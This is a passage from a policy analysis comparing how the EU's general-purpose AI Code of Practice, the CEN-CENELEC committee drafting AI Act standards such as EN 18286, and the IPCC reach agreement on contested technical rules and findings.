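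If there are 15 providers, the chairs' upper estimate, and each releases two models a year that need full outside tests on the four compulsory risks, the industry would need roughly 120 evaluations a year. At 20 business days per evaluation, one team can do about 12 a year, so this would take ten teams working without a break, and more if each team covers only one risk. Ten teams is a lot for a young field, but not an absurd number. The chairs' exception for companies that search early and find nobody qualified therefore seems sensible.

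Companies didn't all want the same things. Hugging Face praised much of the third draft's section on systemic risk, including the greater transparency about release decisions. But according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, some trade bodies insisted that "serious issues remain", including external risk assessments. The chairs still kept outside testing in the final text, which is the best piece of evidence that companies didn't capture the safety chapter.

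### Pressure from Washington

The US government supported the companies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" AI. That month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that tax or fine large technology companies. According to press reports cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the Commission confirmed it had received a letter objecting to the Code.

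The letter arrived after the third draft, so it can't have caused any of that draft's changes, including the one on discrimination. It could have affected the final text, in which the chairs demoted whistleblower protection. But in the same months the chairs also added the duty to search for further systemic risks and required a finding of acceptable risk before release. The Commission refused the letter's boldest request and let the duties for general-purpose models take effect in August 2025 as planned.

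Political pressure may have worked earlier and less directly. At the Paris summit, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft came out a month later. Virkkunen didn't write the text, but the Commission's AI Office had appointed the chairs and gave them legal advice, and the Commission would later decide whether their work was adequate. The chairs could have acted on her promise without any company persuading them. There is no public evidence that they did, and such evidence would probably have to come from one of the chairs.

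### The threat not to sign

Companies also had leverage because the Code is voluntary. Providers can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute explains, so they could credibly threaten not to sign, even though refusing would have meant extra work for them. A code without major signatories would also have embarrassed the Commission.

Shortly before the final text appeared, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit, argued in Tech Policy Press that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". They said this invited those companies to use refusal to sign as a bargaining tool. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the authorities didn't want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The Commission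 met with providers shortly before publication, which is consistent with this account, but nobody has shown that the meetings changed any particular clause.

The Commission also had leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that it could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures, possibly in a stricter version, so a company that pushed too hard risked getting rules it liked even less. Bargaining of this kind should produce concessions on the points companies care about most and firmness elsewhere. The chairs retreated further on copyright than on outside testing, which is consistent with that, but they may simply have found the copyright objections more convincing.

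Most of the large companies signed the code. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Cohere and IBM are also on the Commission's list, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's refusal to sign the code is weaker evidence against capture than it seems. A company that had dictated the rules would presumably have accepted them, but other companies could have shaped the text to suit themselves and not Meta. Meta may also have objected mainly to the copyright chapter or to the idea of a code. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that US companies also refused to sign to show support for their government.

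Accounts of Meta's position in early 2025 differ. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta announced in February that it would not sign the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. A conditional threat would have given the chairs drafting the code a reason to make concessions. If Meta had already made a final decision in February, they had no reason to soften the text to win its signature, and its absence from the signatories in July is weak evidence of how strict the text had become.

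## How do standards bodies turn disagreement into technical requirements?

When participants in the EU code disagreed, the chairs could write a clause and move on. Nobody on a standards committee has that power, so members have to negotiate until the remaining objectors give in or are too few to block the draft. This takes longer and tends to produce a different kind of rule.

The closest comparison with the Code is Joint Technical Committee 21, which belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. It writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These standards don't cover general-purpose models, but the committee faces much the same problem as the Code's chairs did. The Act requires "acceptable" risk and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the committee has to specify what companies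 must do to meet those requirements.

### From a working draft to a vote

A harmonised standard normally goes through seven stages:

1. The Commission requests a standard, and the standards bodies accept the request.
2. National standards bodies nominate experts to a working group, which writes the working drafts.
3. The committee tests support for a draft in an internal ballot.
4. In a public enquiry, each national body collects comments in its own country and votes on the draft.
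5. The working group goes through the comments in resolution meetings and revises the text.
6. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the result.
7. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the standard have its special legal effect.

Anyone in a member country can comment in the public enquiry, even people outside the national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The hypothetical non-profit in Lisbon could therefore send Portugal's standards body a proposal for thirty days of outside testing. It would fill in a form with the clause, its objection and the exact replacement wording, and the working group would record its decision next to the comment. Participants in the Code never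 got a reply like this. The non-profit might not see the reply, though, because CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the cooperating organisations.

Standardisation formally defines consensus as general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a genuine attempt to reconcile the arguments. In a working group, the convenor, the expert who runs the meetings, judges whether an objection is substantial and whether the objector is important. A small charity that objects alone is easier to overrule than a company whose staff sit in several delegations.

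If the national bodies can't agree, they can settle the matter by a weighted vote. A draft passes if at least 55% of the members voting are in favour and those in favour represent at least 65% of the population of all the voting countries. Abstentions don't count. If 20 of 34 bodies vote yes (59%) but represent only 60% of the population, the draft fails.

### Why consensus favours procedures over pass marks

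Suppose three companies sell software that ranks job applicants. A working group is discussing a limit on how much less likely a woman can be to reach the shortlist than an equally qualified man. The companies' products currently show gaps of 2, 5 and 9 percentage points.

A limit of 3 points would shut two of the companies out of the market, and a limit of 6 would shut out one. A company facing exclusion has a strong reason to keep objecting for as long as it can pay somebody to attend. None of the three would oppose a limit of 10, which would protect hardly anyone. All three could also accept a clause that required each provider to measure the gap, decide what gap is acceptable, write down its reasons and review them every year. The convenor could then record consensus, even though the clause would not have changed any woman's chances.

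Another reason for this, besides self-interest, is that the same standard may have to suit a hiring tool, an exam-marking system and a credit score, and one number is unlikely to be right for all of them.

Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, acknowledged to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that focusing on process can make it harder to enforce an outcome, and that many stakeholders prefer "best practice" to enforceable requirements (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for many years, said that a company can complete every step for detecting and reducing bias without necessarily removing the harm.

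Standards bodies can work with numbers, especially when lawmakers have already made the political choice. EU chemicals law limits nickel release from jewellery in prolonged contact with the skin to 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week, and European standards describe how to measure it. Engineers can argue about the test without deciding how many allergies are tolerable, but the AI Act gives Committee 21 no such figure to work with.

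The European Commission pushes in the opposite direction from the companies. In its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, it described the checklist it uses to assess standards. Requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. About a dozen officials applied this checklist to all the committee's drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. ETUC reports that the Commission's comments on the cybersecurity draft later that year led the drafting team to rewrite it extensively.

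A drafter on Committee 21 therefore has to satisfy members who resist hard requirements, then officials who reject soft ones. Going back and forth between the two groups probably causes some of the delay.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people named in others' posts and a few from conference profiles and similar sources. It found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies (55% combined). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%).

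The method relies on experts mentioning the committee online, a weakness the campaigners partly acknowledge. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was exactly 200, the search missed 57 people, and the share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants, unlike most civil servants, have a business reason to advertise their membership.

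A survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 produced nearly the opposite result. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This figure isn't obviously more reliable, because people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer, and some of the independents may be consultants whom the campaigners counted as commercial.

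The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation, but they can only speak, not vote. National delegations vote, and they get their positions from "mirror committees" of members at home. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4% of the French mirror committee and 2 of the 89 members of the British one. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

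According to the same investigation, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed at home and can't vote freely, but can still have influence by helping to form that position and by choosing how firmly to present it.

The large technology companies nevertheless seem to have lost the best-documented dispute. An expert on the committee told the campaigners that these companies had pushed hard to make ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, the European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001. It defines "risk" as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert thought the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

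The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose, and the committee wrote its own standard, going through the international text line by line and departing from it where necessary. A regulator that knew what it wanted was therefore able to overcome a strong commercial preference, but the dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year.

### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

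The Commission made its first request in May 2023. It covered ten aspects of AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to The European Files. The standards were due by August 2025, but by April of that year CEN and CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026, Euronews reported.

In slides included in a Council of the EU document, the standards bodies attributed the delay to technical complexity, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing the work because they preferred to settle matters in international bodies, but the group offered no direct evidence of this.

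The number of objections alone would slow down any committee. In late 2025, the working group on risk management was still dealing with more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on one draft. Discussing each for ten minutes would take about 67 hours of meetings.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC lost patience. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures:

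- A small group of experts who were already active on the committee would finalise the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- If the national bodies voted yes in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote.
- In that case, the committee would address the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

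A few weeks earlier, the boards had also paused new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The rule on comments was probably the most significant change. Under the normal procedure, a good technical comment can improve a draft even when everybody expects it to pass. Under the emergency procedure, even if the Lisbon non-profit found a real error, the standard would still be published with it as long as enough countries voted yes.

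The regulatory news service MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) that several key people involved in the work opposed the decision. Several committee members also warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

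With the deadline gone, the standards bodies had moved some way towards the Code's method. But while the Code's chairs had to be financially independent, the standards bodies drew their drafting group from a committee that any company may send staff to. The Commission has defended this openness, arguing that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs.

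CEN and CENELEC published the first finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. It may not have needed the shortcut, because iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of standards, shows a formal approval vote closing on 11 June, which suggests that the national bodies voted on the final text after all. The Commission then published the standard's reference, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

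The rest of the programme is less advanced. According to an undated fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, issued after EN 18286 was finished, the committee had published 18 documents and had 35 under development. Work on risk management, the subject closest to the Code's safety chapter, was still at the draft stage.

Postponing the high-risk rules has given the committee more time. The first of these rules now start on 2 December 2027, which leaves about a year to finish the standards and let companies adapt to them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

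Committee 21 was faster than average with EN 18286, though, which took about three years and five months from the Commission's first request to the date it became applicable. The average European standard takes six years, and the Commission wants to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The lawmakers' original timetable was arguably the anomaly, since it assumed a new committee could write the first standards of their kind in about a third of the normal time.

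### What EN 18286 specifies

A company that sells the applicant-ranking software can get a fairly good idea of its duties from CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry. The company has to identify the rules that apply to it and have a strategy for complying with them. The draft also has clauses on who is responsible for what, quality objectives, staff competence, verification and validation, data management, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

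An auditor can check most of this, such as whether the company has assigned responsibility for incident reports. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* presents the standard's main achievement as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

The draft's introduction explains that "quality" can be understood as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers, so the company complies by running a system designed to ensure that compliance. The draft leaves the question of how far the software may disadvantage women to other standards, on risk management, accuracy and bias, and to the company's own judgement. An annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights is "informative", which in a standard means that it offers guidance but imposes no requirement.

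Consensus and the Act are both responsible for the draft's focus on procedure. The draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence", both subjects that the Commission's checklist tells drafters to avoid. But Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, which is about how a company organises itself, so lawmakers had chosen a procedural rule before the committee met.

The bias standard will be a better test, because a committee could in principle put a limit in it. Early signs suggest that it won't. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, by James Davenport, who convenes the responsible working group, outlines sections on assessing and reducing bias, with the note "help welcomed" next to "Measures of bias". According to ETUC's December 2025 summary, the standard's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If that wording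 survives, companies' own specifications will help determine which bias the standard covers.

### Money, votes and definitions

Research on older standards suggests that money plays a larger part in the delays than the official explanations indicate. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The task force's work slowed considerably between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial.

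The technology was also becoming more complicated, so to separate the two causes, Simcoe compared the body's standards, which carry its endorsement and require consensus, with its informational documents, which companies have less reason to fight over. Complexity alone should have slowed both kinds of document similarly. Simcoe found that greater commercial participation, which he measured from participants' email addresses, was associated with longer delays for standards in particular. He concluded that conflicts over who would gain from a standard explained much of the slowdown.

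Internet engineers all wanted their equipment to work together, but a company on Committee 21 that dislikes a requirement may benefit from having no standard at all. This is especially so once lawmakers have shown that they will postpone the rules when standards are late. Training more experts would help with a shortage of expertise, but it wouldn't change this incentive.

A standards body can try to end such a conflict by voting, as the Codex Alimentarius Commission did in July 2012. The Commission, run by two United Nations agencies, sets international food standards and normally works by consensus. For years its members had argued about ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States and other meat exporters wanted a limit on residues because it would make treated meat easier to sell abroad. The EU and China, which both banned the drug, opposed setting any limit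 because it would imply that some amount was safe.

The members voted 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions, to allow up to 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle and higher amounts in liver and kidney. If one country had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and there would have been no limit.

The disagreement was partly scientific. The safety assessment relied on a study of six healthy men, which the EU's food safety authority had already found too weak to support a safe daily dose. But many opponents also didn't want growth-promoting drugs in meat production, and no study could have changed their minds. The vote settled neither question. Standards bodies can set a very precise limit by vote, but a majority of two gives the losing side little reason to respect it, and the EU and China, two of the world's largest markets, kept their bans.

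In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, brought together browser makers, advertisers, privacy advocates and academics in the Do Not Track group to give people a way to refuse online tracking. The technical part was almost trivial, because a browser only had to send each website a short signal, in effect a single digit, indicating that its user did not want to be tracked.

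The participants couldn't agree on what websites had to do when they received the signal. Privacy advocates wanted websites to stop collecting most data about people's activity across different sites. Advertisers were willing to stop showing some targeted adverts but wanted to keep collecting much of the data. Both sides could call their position "do not track". In 2012 Microsoft announced that its new browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that the signal would then no longer express a user's choice.

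In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' main proposal, and two months later a leading advertising alliance withdrew. The remaining members eventually wrote a definition of tracking into the group's documents. By then few websites intended to follow it, and the group closed in January 2019 without a finished standard.

The Do Not Track signal was precisely defined, which for a while hid the disagreement about what it meant. The same could happen with AI evaluations if a committee agreed on the format of a test report but left open what result would count as dangerous. Do Not Track also had no law behind it, so the advertisers lost little by leaving. A company that leaves Committee 21 still has to obey the AI Act, and the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

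### Answering to the courts

A private committee's text gains public authority when the European Commission publishes a reference to it, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the legal consequences in two cases.

The first case, *James Elliott* (2016), arose from cracks in a youth centre in Dublin. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier of the stone beneath the building, which contained a mineral that swells. The contract referred to a European standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. A court can therefore decide what EN 18286 requires if a company and a regulator disagree.

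The judges also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies closely and to check their final drafts. The Commission accepts this duty, but says that while it can reject a standard that doesn't meet the law's requirements, it can't interfere with the technical content of one that does. It described its power over the finished Code in much the same way. After the ruling it tightened its checks, which makes the standards bodies more accountable but also makes it harder for their drafts to be approved.

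*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to standards, which standards bodies sell partly to fund their work. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel, and the Commission refused, citing copyright and commercial interests. The court ruled that people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law, including harmonised standards that form part of it. By the same reasoning, anyone should now be able to ask for a free copy of EN 18286.

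The ruling doesn't clearly cover how a committee arrived at its text. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that these documents aren't law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

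This exchange arose from a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, which the Ombudsman decided on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. For now, anyone who wants to know why the fundamental rights annex in draft EN 18286 was only guidance can read the annex, but not the minutes of the committee's discussions of it.

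## What does the IPCC show about agreeing on contested science?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. Anyone who wants to know why a chapter reads as it does can look up the reviewers' comments on each draft and the authors' replies, whereas the minutes behind EN 18286 are closed. The IPCC doesn't tell anyone what to do about climate change, so it faces only half of the task that the Code's chairs had. Researchers have studied for many years how well it assesses the science and where it fails.

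### From nomination to approval

Governments are the IPCC's members, and scientists write its reports. In its rules of procedure, the IPCC (2013) sets out these steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline. They and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau picks the authors, aiming for a range of views, regions and experience.
2. The authors write a first draft from published research. Other experts normally have eight weeks to comment, and at least six.
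3. The authors revise the draft, and both experts and governments comment on the new version for at least eight weeks.
4. The authors finish the chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on the summary once more.
5. Governments meet to approve the summary line by line. They accept the chapters as a whole, without going through each sentence.

Even the shortest of these comment periods is longer than any that participants in the Code had. The IPCC also receives far more comments. Its latest physical-science report, published in 2021, drew 78,007, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024): 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the final government round. Authors have to answer every comment from the first two rounds in writing, which meant 74,849 replies for 234 authors, or about 320 each, over roughly three years.

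In the IPCC's *First Order Draft Review Comments and Responses*, one reviewer's entire comment on a chapter is "Wow", and the authors replied that they took it as a compliment. Other replies record substantial changes. The IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* reports cutting nearly ten pages from the technical summary and dropping or condensing more than 20 figures after complaints about the second draft.

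Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the material they oversee. They check that the authors properly consider comments. They also advise on contentious issues and make sure the text reflects genuine controversies, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies. If a minority view has significant scientific support, the authors must describe it and give the arguments for it.

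The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies only once the report is finished, so a reviewer who gets a poor answer can't challenge it in time. But others can study the record afterwards. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examined government comments on the 2022 summary about mitigation (ways of cutting emissions) and found that IPCC authors were more likely to accept comments from their own country's government.

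Crippa and Bayer don't think governments pressure authors, because authors who worked directly for a government showed no such favouritism. They suspect career incentives, since governments fund research and hand out prestigious appointments. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the favouritism itself. In an experiment, they asked IPCC authors to judge invented comments, and the commenting government's nationality made no difference. Crippa and Bayer attribute this result to the artificial setting. Authors may also find concerns they hear at home easier to understand. Nobody can yet look for a similar pattern in the Code, because most comments on it are unpublished.

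In the final meeting, approval means that the summary is consistent with the chapters, and the rules call for the lead authors' advice on this. The authors can refuse a delegate's proposed sentence if the chapters don't support it. But governments approve the text by consensus, and a determined delegation can hold it up, so the authors have much less power to stop a well-supported sentence from being left out.

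The meetings are gruelling. The Quaker United Nations Office, which attends as an observer, reports that the 2023 session on the latest Synthesis Report ran 48 hours over schedule and that participants went without sleep for the last 24. Observers could speak on a sentence only after all the states had spoken. The Office also reports that at the 2022 session on mitigation, observers could not speak at all in the contact groups, the smaller meetings that work on difficult passages.

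### Words with numbers attached

IPCC authors use two scales to express how sure they are. *Confidence*, from very low to very high, depends on the strength of the evidence and how much studies agree. *Likelihood* terms have fixed probability ranges. "Likely", for example, means a probability above 66%.

The likelihood terms let authors who disagree about a probability agree on wording. Suppose that three of them put the chance of worse droughts in a region at 70%, 80% and 95%. They can't agree on a number, but all three can accept "likely", whereas two of them would reject "very likely". The standards committee in the earlier example also found wording that everyone could accept, but its clause allowed any degree of bias, while "likely" rules out low probabilities. If only half of the events that authors call likely happen, anyone can show that the authors were overconfident.

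Readers often misunderstand the terms, though. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability that the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought possible. One group saw no explanation of the terms, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they liked. The last two columns show how many people gave a range that fitted entirely within the official one:

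| Term | Official meaning | Without the definitions | With the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | 40% | 42% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test. Somebody who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would have failed it, although that is only a slight misunderstanding. About two thirds of the answers for that term overlapped with the official range. But people's best estimates were also too close to 50%, which made them too low for very probable events and too high for very improbable ones.

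As a remedy, Budescu and colleagues tested printing the numbers next to the word in every sentence. A later study covered about 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of them understood the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. The numbers clearly helped, but most people still misunderstood the terms. Budescu (2016) later suggested that the IPCC also let authors narrow the range when the data allow it, for instance to "likely (65%-75%)".

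Even an expert who has memorized the table may not know exactly what a likelihood term measures. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics, which rest on different ideas of probability. He concludes that the terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method.

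These problems matter for the Code because it lets companies estimate risks in words without a common table defining them. One company's "moderate" might mean a 1 in 100 chance and another's 1 in 10,000. If people misread terms that have official definitions, an AI Office official is unlikely to do better with terms that each company defines for itself.

### The burning embers

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but didn't define "dangerous". IPCC authors could not define it scientifically, since the answer depends partly on values. In 2001 they instead offered governments a diagram that became known as the burning embers. It has five bars, one for each "reason for concern", such as extreme weather or damage to unique ecosystems. Global temperature rises along each bar, and the colour changes from white through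 yellow to red as the risk grows. They left out green because it might have suggested that some warming was safe.

*Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, traces the diagram's history. Several of them have worked on IPCC reports, so they know the process firsthand but are not neutral about it. In their account, the 2001 authors read the research, debated it at their meetings and placed the colours by consensus, but did not systematically document how they did so.

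For the 2007 report, a largely new team reassessed the risks. Early drafts had a placeholder for an updated diagram, but neither the finished chapter nor the summary that governments approved included the diagram. While the report was being prepared, some people had argued that the risk levels depended too much on expert judgement. A scientific journal later published the updated diagram.

Governments' line-by-line editing can't fully explain this omission, because the diagram was missing from the chapter too. Governments also approved the underlying judgements as text. But readers of the summary lost a diagram that showed at a glance the temperature at which each risk became high. The substance survived in a less precise form, which still counts as dilution under the definition used for the Code.

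The critics' objection to the method had some merit. Between the 2001 and 2007 assessments, the average temperature at which risks passed from moderate to high fell from 2.85°C to 1.5°C. Zommers and colleagues think new research explains most such changes. But only two of the 2007 chapter's 19 authors had worked on the 2001 version, and neither team had recorded its method in detail, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the drop came from better science and how much from the change of authors.

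The diagram returned to the summary in 2014, with a confidence level for each change of colour and with purple for very high risk. In 2019, IPCC authors introduced a formal procedure for a special report on land. They put results from more than 300 papers in a shared database, then agreed on what each level of risk meant. A risk was moderate, for instance, if it was likely to affect fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares.

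Eight experts then worked through three rounds. In the first, each privately gave a best estimate and a range, with reasons, for the temperature at which each risk moved up a level. In the second, they saw their colleagues' anonymous answers and could revise their own. In the third, they discussed the remaining differences with a facilitator until they reached consensus. Anonymity made it harder for a famous or forceful expert to sway the rest.

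IPCC experts found that they could usually narrow a temperature range only by accepting lower confidence in it. Their "burning embers" diagrams can show this uncertainty by fading gradually from yellow to red. Anyone who writes a fixed threshold into a safety rule faces the same trade-off but can't show it in the rule, because a model scores either above or below a threshold such as 30%.

### What governments take out

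The most detailed evidence on how governments change the summaries comes from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), which compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments. Every summary grew by between 17% and 53% during government review and approval.

Delegates can dilute a plain statement by adding qualifications, so growth in a summary's length isn't good evidence against dilution. The deletions are more informative, and they were concentrated in two summaries. In the 2007 summary on impacts, which left out the burning embers diagram, authors and delegates deleted 47 words for every 100 they added. They deleted 33 in the 2014 summary on mitigation and no more than 17 in each of the other six.

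The mitigation summary lost three figures and ten panels that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. A chart of emissions by income group has obvious implications for which countries should cut the most, so a delegate could object to it without disputing its data.

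Later that year, a box on the convention's aim of preventing dangerous interference disappeared from the draft summary of the Synthesis Report, which combined the findings of the whole assessment. A box on the same subject in the summary on impacts had grown by a third during that summary's approval, so the outcome seems to depend on the meeting as well as the subject.

Political resistance doesn't always succeed. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on how much carbon dioxide humanity can emit in total for a given level of warming. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how this idea entered the IPCC's reports, the passage was among the most controversial topics and reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The IPCC authors had expected trouble and prepared the supporting chapter sentence by sentence. The passage survived and nearly doubled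 in length, from 145 words to 275.

Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. The scientists made 598 of them (67%) before the meeting, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, added examples and emphasis. The study is fairly reassuring, but one of its authors, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group responsible for that summary. A critic might have classified some of the changes of emphasis as concessions.

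Comparing individual passages may also miss how governments reach agreement. De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, used ethnographic methods to study the approval of the 2014 Synthesis Report. She found that authors and governments reach consensus on the document as a whole rather than on individual statements, as each tries to see its own perspective reflected. A government may accept a sentence it dislikes because it got its way on another page. If so, a deleted passage isn't necessarily a net loss, and keeping a passage may have required a concession elsewhere.

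Scientists may dilute some findings without any pressure from governments. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, norms such as restraint and dispassion make scientists more wary of exaggerating a danger than of understating it. They pointed to effects of warming that scientists had underpredicted, particularly in IPCC reports. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a lead author of the IPCC's 2014 health chapter suggests that authors may also avoid clear statements after repeated rounds of critical comments.

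Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) also consider the IPCC's reporting conservative but attribute this to its openness about uncertainty, which would be hard to reduce without making the reports less honest. A more basic objection is that an estimate that turned out too low may have reflected the evidence available at the time rather than bias. The IPCC has also made estimates that were too high. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow, but the world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade.

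The embers offer some support for Brysse's argument. If the early reports had been equally likely to overstate and understate the risks, later reports should have moved the colours up about as often as down. They mostly moved them down, so the same risk level began at a lower temperature. For large-scale events such as the collapse of an ice sheet, the start of high risk fell from about 5.5°C to below 2°C. One exception was the risk from extreme weather, which began at slightly higher temperatures in 2014 than in 2007. The pattern suggests that the early reports were cautious about overstating risks, but new discoveries could also explain it.

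An omission from an IPCC summary also does less damage than an omission from the Code. The chapters behind the 2014 mitigation summary still contain the analysis of emissions by region and income, and anybody can read it. The Code has no fuller version behind it, and when the chairs dropped the comparable scale for risk tiers, companies no longer had to use one.

### The decision the IPCC doesn't make

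The 2007 team listed seven criteria for judging which climate risks matter most. They applied six, including the size of an impact, its timing and whether it is reversible. They left the seventh, the importance of what is at risk, to policymakers.

The IPCC's work follows that division of labour. Its authors describe the risk at 1.5°C, 2°C or 4°C, and its summaries are supposed to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Governments chose a limit in separate negotiations, agreeing in Paris in 2015 to hold warming "well below 2°C". The IPCC's findings informed that choice, but its authors didn't have to agree on a limit.

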